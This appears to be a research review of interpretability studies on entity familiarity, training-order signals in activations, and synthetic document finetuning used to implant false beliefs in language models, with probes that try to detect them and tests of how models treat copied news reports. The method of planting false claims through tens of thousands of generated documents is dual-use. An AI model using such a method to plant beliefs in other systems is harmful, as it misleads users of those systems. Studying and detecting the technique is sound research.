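A signal that only separates known from unknown entities could not measure how often a model saw each one in training. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether familiarity comes in degrees, using 1,200 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and 240 invented names. A probe learned to separate the 30% of real entities with the most Polish Wikipedia page views from the invented ones. In seven models with substantial training on Polish, the probe's score also rose with page views, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In five Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models the correlation was at most 0.11, so the probe could tell real entities from invented ones but hardly distinguished famous entities from obscure ones.

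Two of the Polish models can be compared with the versions their developers started from. Further pretraining on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Either more frequent or more recent exposure could explain the increase, because the Polish text added mentions of names that are common in Polish and came at the end of training. Page views also measure readers' interest rather than how often a name appears in training data.

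A model can also recognize a name without correctly recalling facts about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) found that activations separated well-known Polish entities from invented ones almost perfectly even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But that model answered none of the questions about 42 well-known athletes fully correctly, while an 11-billion-parameter model answered 19 fully correctly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* describes a class of false answers whose subjects produce activations about as large as those behind correct answers. These false answers made up 1% of answers about the least viewed subjects and 14% of those about the most viewed.

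### A direction for training order

To study recency directly, researchers need to control when a model learns each fact. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 historical figures. They replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf" so that the model couldn't use what it had already learned about the person. They divided the people into six groups and trained on one group after another, with four questions per person and five epochs per group.

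Afterwards they gave the model a question that it had not trained on, "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations at the last token before the answer. Let $c_k$ be the average of these activations over the people from stage $k$. The difference between the last and first averages gives a direction, $v=c_6-c_1$, and the position of each stage along it is

$$p_k=\frac{c_k\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

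The six positions were in exact training order. If $v$ comes from the same run, the last stage must lie further along than the first, but the calculation doesn't guarantee the order of the four middle stages. The researchers also averaged $v$ over two training runs and several test questions, and the averaged direction correctly ordered the stages of two other runs with different strings. A direction computed from stages 5 and 6 alone ordered the earlier stages too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model, since separate finetuning runs would otherwise have been unlikely to produce nearly parallel lines.

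Averages can be in order even when individual cases overlap too much to tell apart. The researchers therefore trained probes on 80% of the strings and tested them on the rest, which the language model had learned but the probes had not seen. The probes distinguished the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They were less accurate for adjacent stages, especially early ones, so stages 1 and 2 were harder to tell apart than stages 5 and 6. In a version with aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and more varied sentences, the probes distinguished the first stage from the last with about 80% accuracy.

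The model could also learn to report the stage itself. After two-stage training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues finetuned it on some of the strings to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the strings left out of this finetuning. The model can therefore use this information in an answer, but only after training for that purpose. The researchers do not claim that models use it otherwise.

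The signal also seems to reflect when a model trained on a name more than when it trained on a particular fact. In another experiment, every string appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe identified the stage in which the model had trained on a particular question, such as when a person was born, with only about 60% accuracy. A similar signal in a large model might therefore indicate when the model last trained on Ines Tolvay's name, but not when it last trained on text giving her birthplace.

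### How amount and recency mix

Three further experiments changed how much the model trained on a group, when it did so, or both:

| Change | Amount of training | Last exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 epochs on one stage instead of 5 | Higher for that stage | Same place in the sequence | The stage moves further toward the recent end |
| An old stage repeated as a seventh | Higher for that stage | Now the latest | The stage moves to the recent end |
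| 30 epochs on all six groups mixed together | Equal for all | Equal for all | The original order remains, but the stages lie closer together |

In the first experiment, more training had the same kind of effect as more recent training, so a position along the direction can't be read as a date. A group trained heavily long ago could in principle share its position with a group trained lightly and recently. All the stages stayed in order after one received 15 epochs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a larger imbalance, such as a 30-epoch stage followed by a 3-epoch one, would reverse the order, but they did not test this.

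When the model trained on an old stage again, that stage moved to the recent end of the direction, which suggests that the latest exposure matters more than the first. The direction cannot simply encode when the model first saw a name, because that date had not changed. Repetition also increases the amount of training, so this experiment does not isolate recency, but amount alone is an unlikely explanation because tripling it in the first experiment left the order intact. Repeating a stage sometimes moved other stages too. After the model trained on stage 2 again, some of the stages in between appeared in reverse order, which a simple record of dates would not produce.

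The result from mixed training is the hardest to explain. By the end of it, the model had trained on every group for 35 epochs and had seen all of them equally recently. Probes trained at that point still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, or 60% with the more natural data. Neither the amount of exposure nor its recency can explain this. The average time of all exposures differs slightly between groups, but it does not fit the results well either. Five mixed epochs would halve the gap between the groups' average times and 30 would reduce it to a seventh, whereas probe accuracy fell in the first few epochs and then stayed mostly flat. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to remove a difference that does not interfere with prediction.

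Names the model had never seen were at the opposite end of the direction from recent ones. Old names drift toward the unseen end, which is a problem for using the direction to measure familiarity. From the fourth stage on, the first group was indistinguishable from groups the model had not yet trained on. A second direction, computed from the difference between seen and unseen groups, separated the two and also put the stages in order. The known-entity features may therefore reflect a signal that includes recency, although Krasheninnikov and colleagues allow that both could come from a more general representation of confidence.

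### Five passes over four examples, or one over twenty

One comparison seems to address the difference between repetition and context diversity. In the standard setting, the model trained five times on each of four examples about a person. In the alternative, it trained once on each of 20 distinct examples. Both settings used the same amount of text, and the probes for training order were equally accurate in both.

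The model still encoded the order when it never saw the same example twice, so the order signal does not require repetition. This counters the objection that the signal depends on memorizing particular sentences, which repeated examples encourage.

The result does not show that repeated and varied exposure leave the same trace. Within each model, every person received the same kind of exposure. The probes learned to separate early strings from late ones, and the researchers never used a probe to separate repeated strings from varied ones. The activations may still differ between the two conditions along a direction unrelated to training order.

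Testing that question would require mixing both kinds of exposure in one model. Researchers could train the model on four examples repeated five times each for half the people and 20 examples shown once each for the other half, shuffled into a single stage so that neither half is more recent. They would then train a probe to tell the halves apart and test it on strings left out of the probe's training. Even a successful probe might be detecting how well the model recalls each person, since varied wording can improve recall, so the researchers would also have to compare people whose facts the model recalls equally well. The test would still not measure whether the model can sense source independence.

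### Could the direction be confidence in disguise?

A model may produce larger activations for recent material, predict it better, or be more certain about what comes next. A probe could use any of these differences without detecting training order itself. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues sorted strings from a two-stage model into bins by several statistics at once, then kept equal numbers of early and late strings in each bin. Probes trained on this balanced data should have done no better than guessing if they relied only on those statistics. Because balancing discarded some data, the researchers compared these probes with others trained on random subsets of the same size.

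Balancing six statistics of the activations, including their overall size, made a clear difference at only two or three of the last ten token positions. At another position, the activations for early and late strings had the same average size, and a probe still reached about 70% accuracy. The researchers separately balanced seven statistics of the model's output scores, such as how spread out its predictions were. This made a larger difference, but again at only two positions. They also had the model continue the text 20 times from each position and measured how uncertain and varied the continuations were. Balancing these measures lowered accuracy by several points at most positions. Confidence seems to explain some of the signal, but far from all of it.

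The direction for training order may partly be a direction for prediction accuracy, if the model predicts recent data better. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, an informal experiment on the same model, found that a linear formula applied to the activations at a token could estimate the score the model had given that token just before reading it. In most layers in the second half of the model, these estimates explained over 60% of the variation in the score.

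Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the probabilities of earlier tokens, which comes close to what this explanation requires, and balancing them had almost no effect at most positions. However, they did not balance the probability of the correct answer to a question about the person. A probe could still be detecting how well the model has learned each person's facts, which likely depends on both the amount and the recency of training.

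The researchers found the same pattern in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B, where they trained only a small set of added parameters. In the Llama model, probes separated the first stage from the last with about 85% accuracy. Probes did no better than chance when the model had trained on all the groups together from the start, when it had not been finetuned, or when the researchers shuffled the labels.

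### From finetuning to pretraining

Training order was probably easier to detect in this experiment than it would be after pretraining. Each name appeared in only one stage, while a name in a shuffled corpus can appear at any point. The finetuning data was also small and uniform, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether a model trained from scratch would develop the same direction.

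There is some evidence, from the probabilities models give to text rather than from their activations, that pretraining order leaves a trace. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model derives from another and found that Pythia and OLMo models give higher probabilities to training examples they saw later. The effect is too noisy to date a single example, but it is clear across many. It persisted in over 40 finetuned versions of the models, with a p-value of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. A Pythia model's probabilities had close to zero correlation with the training order of a separately trained model, so the effect does not come from later examples happening to be easier to predict.

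The earlier paper *Pythia* (2023) seems to conflict with this. It reports that training order had little effect on which strings a model could reproduce word for word, and that roughly equal numbers of these strings came from each part of training. The two findings could both be true if late exposure makes a string slightly more probable without making the model recite it. A recency effect that small would be a poor guide to any particular fact.

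The most direct evidence for facts comes from models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on annotated Wikipedia text. They tested a billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted how often each fact's subject and answer had appeared together since the previous test. The model was more likely to learn frequent facts, but it also forgot 5.2% of the facts with over 1,000 joint appearances and learned 8% of those with ten or fewer. The share of facts learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the effect of frequency may be confounded with when a fact appears in training.

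Merullo and colleagues' counts by training batch could help separate frequency from recency. A researcher could select names that appeared three times, some last mentioned early in training and others near the end, and check whether a probe for exposure count scores them differently. The reverse comparison would match the time of the last mention and vary the count. This works for rare names, but names with 1,000 randomly placed mentions barely vary in recency. The chance that none of those mentions falls in the final 1% of training is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

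Facts that developers implant after pretraining are another difficult case, because a probe that separates them from older knowledge may only be detecting that the model learned them last.

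## Facts implanted through machine-written documents

Exposure count, context diversity and the number of sources usually rise together in ordinary training data, but researchers can separate them by producing the data themselves. They make up a claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and train another model on those documents. The implanted claim is an extreme version of the factory's 400 jobs. It has a high exposure count and appears in news articles, textbooks and scripts, but every document comes from one description and one generator. If models retain any information about source independence, they should hold such a claim more weakly than an ordinary fact, or their activations should differ between the two.

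*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a generator that produces widely varied documents from a single source. One language model writes five to eight paragraphs about a world in which the claim is beyond dispute, along with a list of eighteen document types. A second model then writes the documents, combining these types with six registers, three lengths and four stances toward the claim, such as stating it outright or mentioning it in passing. There are 1,296 possible combinations, and the target is 500 documents per claim. A final edit removes hedging and any allusion to the truth.

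Machine-written documents can still show signs of their shared origin. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, counted 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their documents before they told the generator which names to avoid. A person who kept seeing that name in unrelated articles would soon suspect a common author, but Højmark and Scheurer did not test whether a model would.

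### From one description to 40,000 documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the method, which is called synthetic document finetuning. It also starts from a several-paragraph description of the claim, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. The description for a claim about stock traders, for example, cites an invented economist, an analysis of 14 million trades by an Oxford institute and brain scans from Stanford. A language model proposes document types, suggests ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them once.

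The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mix them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document, both of which make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They then finetune Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that has already learned to act as a chat assistant. Each model normally receives one of 24 claims, which fall into four classes:

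| Class | Example | Relation to earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| After the knowledge cutoff | A failed uprising against Syria's Assad regime in December 2024 was swiftly crushed | Nothing in the training data contradicts it |

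Plausible claims were easier to implant. The best predictor was the probability the unmodified model assigned to the false answer to a multiple-choice question, which explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. This pattern is reasonable in itself, because Bayes' rule requires more evidence for less probable claims. But a reasoner who knew that the generator would have written the same 40,000 documents whether or not the claim was true would not change its mind about any of the claims.

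### Tests of belief

Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic document finetuning with stating the claim in the model's instructions and with AlphaEdit, which directly changes the parameters that link a subject to an object. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

The first tests checked whether a model used the claim in tasks that didn't ask about it. A model that has learned that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F should use that temperature when it writes software for an oven, and should include higher maintenance costs when it estimates a bakery's budget. Finetuned models generally did this, except with some egregious claims. Models given the claim only in their instructions also did well, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed.

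To challenge the finetuned and instructed models, the researchers told them that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the false claim over four turns. The instructed models often gave in, while the finetuned models mostly held on to all but the least plausible claims and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Some egregious beliefs were inconsistent. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

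Longer reasoning had little effect on implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and used four methods to make it think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods consistently weakened the beliefs, and the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. However, the researchers acknowledge that models may not have been trained to question what they firmly believe.

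Detailed evidence in the prompt was much more effective. Belief in the implanted claims dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned a full description of the truth. But for most classes of claim, a search that returned the false description moved the unmodified model about as far toward the false claim, so an implanted claim with one origin was about as easy to override as the genuine knowledge it had replaced. That counts against the idea that single-source claims are easier to override, although both results may have more to do with how much models rely on search results.

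A model could also pass these tests by pretending to believe the claim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that establishing what a finetuned model believes is ultimately as hard as it is for any other model. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple pretence. They told an unmodified model to pretend the claim was true, and it did well on direct questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause harm, it abandoned subtle and before-cutoff claims more readily than the finetuned models did.

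### Quantity, diversity and apparent reliability

Slocum and colleagues also changed the documents themselves, which shows more directly what kind of support a model responds to:

| What varied | What stayed the same | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents | How the documents were generated | Usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens) and kept rising for egregious claims |
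| 2,000 documents repeated, or 40,000 used once | Number of training steps | Little change for plausible claims; a fall from 80% to 50% for one egregious claim |
| Number of different prompts for generating documents | 40,000 documents | Little change on direct questions; large gains on indirect ones |
| People and institutions: well known, fictional or absent | Most of the other text | No clear difference |
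| Technical or everyday language | Subject matter | Everyday language lowered belief on some tests |

In the first row, more documents meant both more exposures and more distinct texts. The second row separates the two. For plausible claims, training about 20 times on each of 2,000 documents worked roughly as well as training once on each of 40,000. Højmark and Scheurer found something similar with two open models from OpenAI. They kept the total at about 20.5 million tokens, and in several experiments three passes over a smaller set of documents gave better recall than one pass over a larger set. Both sets of documents were still far more varied than Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies, so the results don't show that one repeated text would be enough.

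The third row concerns context diversity more directly. For the low-diversity case, the researchers replaced the documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as models trained on the documents when asked directly about the claim, but much worse at using it in estimates and inferences. O'Neill and colleagues found the same gap between reciting a fact and applying it. A direct question would therefore reveal little about how varied a claim's contexts had been, even if that variety greatly affected how the model reasoned with the claim.

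A language model revised the finished documents to vary how reliable they seemed. One version replaced all the invented people and institutions with famous ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed every affiliation and sign of credibility. Belief was about equally strong in all three cases. Rewriting the documents in everyday language weakened belief, especially when the model trained on them had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false versions. But those descriptions are highly technical, and the rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not be what weakened belief.

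The version without names or institutions also has some bearing on source independence. A document that cites an Oxford institute and a Stanford laboratory seems to have at least two sources, even though one generator invented both. Cutting these references removes much of the appearance of independent support, yet belief did not fall. The researchers did not design this as a test of independence, though, and even without the references, a textbook and a news article still seem to have different authors.

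The null result has other limits. Every document in a given version was equally credible, so the model never had to choose between a reliable source and an unreliable one. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggesting that models can learn to put more trust in documents that look reliable. With 40,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims may also have been too high to rise much further, so a small effect of reliability might be visible only with a few thousand.

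In another experiment, the researchers started with poor documents, some of which contradicted the description, mentioned the claim only vaguely or contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Revising them to match the description or state the claim more directly greatly strengthened belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect. This could favour a single source over many, because three hundred reporters would contradict one another on some details and leave out others, whereas a generator with one description can repeat the same story every time. The experiment doesn't establish this, however, because it removed inconsistencies in the implanted story itself, not the minor disagreements that separate reporting produces.

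### Documents that admit they are false

The synthetic documents seem to cite many studies, so a reader who took them at face value could reasonably believe them. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried starting every document with a statement that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the statement also listed the false parts.

These disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The model could understand the disclaimers, since it easily recognised that the documents were false when it was shown them and asked whether they were trustworthy. Even without a disclaimer, the original model rated the documents for many of the claims as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers. Teaching a model about the technique beforehand, through 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post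 describing it, made no difference either.

This is strong evidence that a model can recognise a document's origin while reading it without this affecting how much it learns from the document. A simple explanation is that the training loss counts errors in predicting the sentences after a disclaimer just as it counts any others, and learning the claim helps the model predict those sentences. The effect on egregious claims shows that disclaimers sometimes matter, but those are also the cases where the documents conflict most with what the model learned earlier.

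Under some conditions, a model can learn text without adopting its claims. In one variant, Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations containing an instruction that identified the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the belief. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role rather than how it answers sincerely. The same kind of instruction was less effective in documents, where it prevented belief in the egregious claims but only weakened belief in the rest.

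### A standard truth probe

A model might register an implanted claim as different and still answer as though it were true, and its answers alone wouldn't reveal this. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a truth probe, a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones, on the activations of each edited model. The training set had 200 statements that sorted real things into categories, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to pairs of answers about the implanted claim, such as the inverse cube law and the inverse square law, and counted how often it classified the false answer as true and the true one as false.

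For most implanted claims, the probe classified the claim as true at a high rate after finetuning. The main exceptions were the most egregious claims. The activations for an implanted claim thus resembled those for true statements more than those for false ones. Finetuning also made the original fact look false to the probe.

This test is not very demanding, because models that were only given the claim in their instructions also did well, even though they often abandoned the claim when challenged. The result also depends on the format of the statements. When the researchers used ordinary conversations instead of multiple-choice answers, the probe often classified false statements as true even in the unmodified model, so it probably generalised poorly to that format.

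### A stricter probe

The standard probe was not trained on any implanted claims, so it could not learn what might distinguish them. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, using the same method. They added 20 facts that they had not implanted, then trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. This probe could use any difference in the activations between implanted falsehoods and true statements, provided the difference also held on a new topic.

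This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. The exceptions were all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims, which it could not distinguish from true statements.

The 20 true implanted facts are an important control. Without them, every implanted fact would be false, while every fact that was not implanted would keep its ordinary true and false versions. A probe could then do well by detecting that a fact came from machine-written text or that the model had learned it recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a probe can detect recent learning. The true implanted facts share both properties with the false ones, so the probe has to rely on some other signal to do well.

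When the researchers removed these facts from the probe's training data, the probe got better at detecting the before-cutoff falsehoods, although two of the five still largely passed as true. All the after-cutoff claims still passed as true. Synthetic training therefore leaves detectable traces, and the control prevents a probe from relying on them alone.

But the control doesn't make the two groups equal in every respect. The false claims in three of the four classes contradict what the model learned in pretraining, whereas many pretraining documents may have supported a true fact. The writing may also differ, because a generator following the same procedure for both may present an odd claim as a remarkable discovery and a familiar fact as routine.

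### Falsehood, style and missing corroboration

To find out what a probe of this kind responds to, Slocum and colleagues compared its direction with features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Ferrando and colleagues used to find signs of familiarity. They set the probe's direction $w$ by a simpler method, based on the difference between average activations for true and false statements. For each feature with direction $d_k$, they then calculated

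$$s_k=d_k\cdot w$$

A positive score means that the feature points toward "true" and a negative one that it points toward "false". The researchers looked through the 20 features with the largest scores and interpreted them by reading text that activated them. Some examples are:

| Text that activates the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| False statements about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsubstantiated claims | −0.29 |
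| Impossible "what if" scenarios | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | 0.31 |
| True/false labels and other classifications | 0.33 |
| "Normal" cases, as opposed to unusual ones | 0.34 |

One would expect a truth probe to use the features for false statements and true/false labels. The feature for hypothetical scenarios suggests that a model may represent some implanted claims a little like thought experiments. The features for normality and caution are harder to connect with truth, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that they come from the writing. Their synthetic documents contain words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and often present the claim as unexpected but true. A probe could use this wording without detecting any doubt about the claim. These are interpretations of a few features, and the researchers did not change the features to see whether the probe's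 accuracy dropped.

The same quirk affects what the models say about themselves. When the researchers asked finetuned models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. The researchers also asked models trained without the marker and web pages to name something false they had recently learned, and then something true. These models mentioned the implanted claim about equally often in both cases, which suggests that it came up because it was prominent rather than because the models registered it as doubtful or weakly supported.

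Missing corroboration is different from both falsehood and style. The lighthouse at Carrow Point may have 212 steps even though only one newsletter says so, and many people can make the same mistake independently. Someone could also describe a well-supported discovery in breathless prose. A conspiracy theory is closer to an uncorroborated claim, since many people repeat it on little evidence. But the text that activates this feature often states that there is no evidence, so the feature could be responding to those statements instead of to a pattern of support across documents.

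The synthetic documents were the only support for the after-cutoff claims, because the model's earlier training contained no reports of them. A probe that detects a lack of independent sources should have identified these claims easily, but this one missed all of them. It was much better at identifying claims that conflict with basic knowledge. The results fit better with a probe that detects conflict with earlier knowledge, possibly helped by style, than with one that detects a lack of independent sources.

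A probe can also miss a difference that the activations do contain. Slocum and colleagues call the missed claims "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge, but the probe had to find one direction that worked across very different topics. Another direction might still separate these claims from true facts with the same topic or date. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), if researchers fit a truth probe while a model is following instructions about what to answer, the probe may be unable to distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, and so fail even though the truth is still linearly readable.

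### Reading words from the activations

Sutradhar and Roger examined implanted claims with a Jacobian lens instead of training a new truth probe. The lens estimates how activations in the middle of a model affect its final output and translates them into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while the model processed an answer. They mainly wanted to produce a model that would accept any claim in a marked part of its prompt. For comparison, they also finetuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B in the ordinary way, each on 10,000 documents about one claim.

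In the original model, false claims brought up these words well above the usual level. In the ordinarily finetuned copies, other false claims still did, but the implanted claim did not. The models apparently still marked other false claims as false internally, but no longer did this for what they had learned from the synthetic documents.

This result is compatible with the stricter probe's success. The lens detects only what leans toward a chosen list of words, while a trained probe can use any consistent difference, including a writer's preference for surprises. A researcher may therefore be able to recognise an implanted claim even if the model shows no sign of treating it as false. The list also contained no words for weak support, such as "unconfirmed" or "rumour", so the lens could have missed signs of doubt in the model about a claim's source.

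Training heavily on one source may weaken a model's general sense of what exists. Sutradhar and Roger gave models 24 real and 24 fictional names, asked whether each was real or fictional, and compared the probability of "real" for the two groups. Some fictional names were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, such as a material called orrenite. The models finetuned on a single claim lost much of the original model's ability to separate the two groups. Part of what looks like belief in an implanted claim may therefore be a broader tendency to treat unfamiliar things as real.

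## Copies and independent reports

News reports also often come from the same source, because outlets reprint agency stories, share articles within a media group and rework press releases. Someone who finds the Velm bridge story on five sites can't easily tell whether five reporters rang the bridge authority or only one did. Researchers have tested how language models handle such reports both when they are in the prompt, where a model can compare them side by side, and when the model trains on them.

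### How much news is copied

Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of articles had a near-copy at another outlet, based on a random sample of 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, which left out the matching articles for many copies, and because the software can't detect thoroughly reworded copies.

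The researchers classified 150 linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant and found 27 errors, in which the pair shared only boilerplate, such as a login page. When they deleted boilerplate before the comparison, the share of correct links rose from 82% to 97% and the overall figure stayed at 18.9%. Of the 123 real copies, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, 8 reproduced a press release and 1 came from an aggregator. Most copied stories did not spread far. Of 12,243 groups of near-copies, 7,550 involved two outlets and only 165 involved more than ten.

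A second sample shows how hard it is to recognise a common source once the wording differs. It contained 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event but had little text in common. Two of the researchers labelled them separately and agreed on 225, of which 100 were independent reports and 63 had the same source. (The others covered different events or were unclear.)

The researchers then calculated what share of the names, numbers and quotations in the later article was missing from the earlier one. The median was 68% for independent reports, 57% for articles with a common source, and 21% for rewrites by a language model. Flagging pairs below 40% identified 91% of the machine rewrites and wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent reports, but identified only 17% of the pairs with a common source. Journalists who rework a press release usually add names and figures. Text therefore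 contains some clues about whether sources are independent, but these are weak when people have done the rewriting, and a model that learns only from text has little other evidence.

### Three reports in a prompt

To test whether models treat copies as confirmation, Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as where a person was born. They showed four models each claim with one or more news reports stating it, and asked whether the claim was true. The models were Llama 3.2 from Meta, phi4 from Microsoft, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro from Google, all well behind the newest systems. Each report was one sentence, preceded by the name of an invented outlet. Because the people don't exist, the models had almost nothing but the reports to judge by. Without reports, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

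| Model | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies and a one-source note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Two more copies made Llama 3.2 and phi4 far more likely to accept a false claim. Llama 3.2 changed its answer to "True" for 52 of the 80 claims and phi4 for 55, and neither changed an answer the other way. The smaller increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash's acceptance rate was already too high to rise much.

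Accepting more claims after three identical reports is not necessarily a mistake. Three reporters could each write "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima" without seeing one another's work. The last column is a clearer test, because the note states that all the reports reprint one wire story and are one source. An ideal reasoner would then be only as confident as it was after a single report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 did not change their answers significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, accepting none of the claims although it had accepted 64% after one report without a note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that carried the note.

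Part of this overcorrection comes from the forced choice between "True" and "False". When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "Unsure", it chose that answer for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them after three copies with the note, which is close to treating the copies as one source. It answered "True" for 59% of the claims after three copies without the note, and for all of them after three different wordings.

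Even related reports should never count for less than one report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for estimates with normally distributed errors of equal variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. The number of independent reports that $k$ such reports are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Three reports count as three independent ones if the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is 0, as 1.5 if $\rho=0.5$ and as one if $\rho=1$. The 300 reporters who established Ines Tolvay's birthplace would count as about 9.7 if $\rho=0.1$, and adding more reporters could never raise this above 10. The formula concerns numerical estimates, not true-or-false claims, but it shows why it can be wrong to count every report and also wrong to count each source only once. The paper's test compares models' answers with exact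 Bayesian ones in artificial worlds, where two sources each send three reports and the researchers control how dependent those reports are.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims when the three reports were worded differently than when they were identical, but different wording does not prove that reports are independent, as the example of the factory's 400 jobs shows. When a note described the differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. With the note, it rejected every claim only when the reports were identical. Phi4 still accepted 99% of claims when given the same note with differently worded reports, and Flash accepted 97%. Unlike the other models, Llama 3.2 accepted claims less often when the wording varied than when the reports were exact copies.

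Other variations show which clues the models relied on:

| Three identical reports | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From three invented outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| All from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| With a false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| With a table tracing each to one wire story | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
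| From Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |

Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets but not to repetition, while phi4 responded to both. Different outlet names don't reliably indicate independent reports, since reprints also appear under different names. The false note, which gave a reason for confidence, didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did follow notes that gave a reason for doubt. The drop for phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last row may be reasonable, because rival agencies seldom publish the same sentence by chance.

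Acceptance did not always rise with the number of copies. With ten copies, it fell to 44% in Llama 3.2 and 50% in phi4. Prompt length does not explain the fall in phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when the researchers placed three copies among seven unrelated reports.

At least one model can therefore use information about a shared source when the prompt supplies it. This doesn't show that the model retains such information from its training documents.

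### Repetition, credibility and the number of sources

A prompt can also set a repeated claim against a more credible source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or organisation, and had them choose between the two answers. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

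The researchers then strengthened the weakest side. They started with one table from a government agency and one from a social media user, and added support for the user's answer in three ways:

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
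| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

Both conditions with two tables made every model prefer the social media answer. When two users were named above a single table, the models kept to the government's answer.

The first two rows vary the number of sources while keeping the number of exposures nearly fixed. The model read the claim twice in both, and the second user added only about 4 points. The first and last rows have the same number of users, and the second copy of the table added about 28 points. These differences are only a rough guide because they are calculated from averages of absolute changes. Two usernames are also weak evidence of two independent sources, so a reader might be right to give the second one little weight, but that doesn't justify the large effect of printing one user's table twice.

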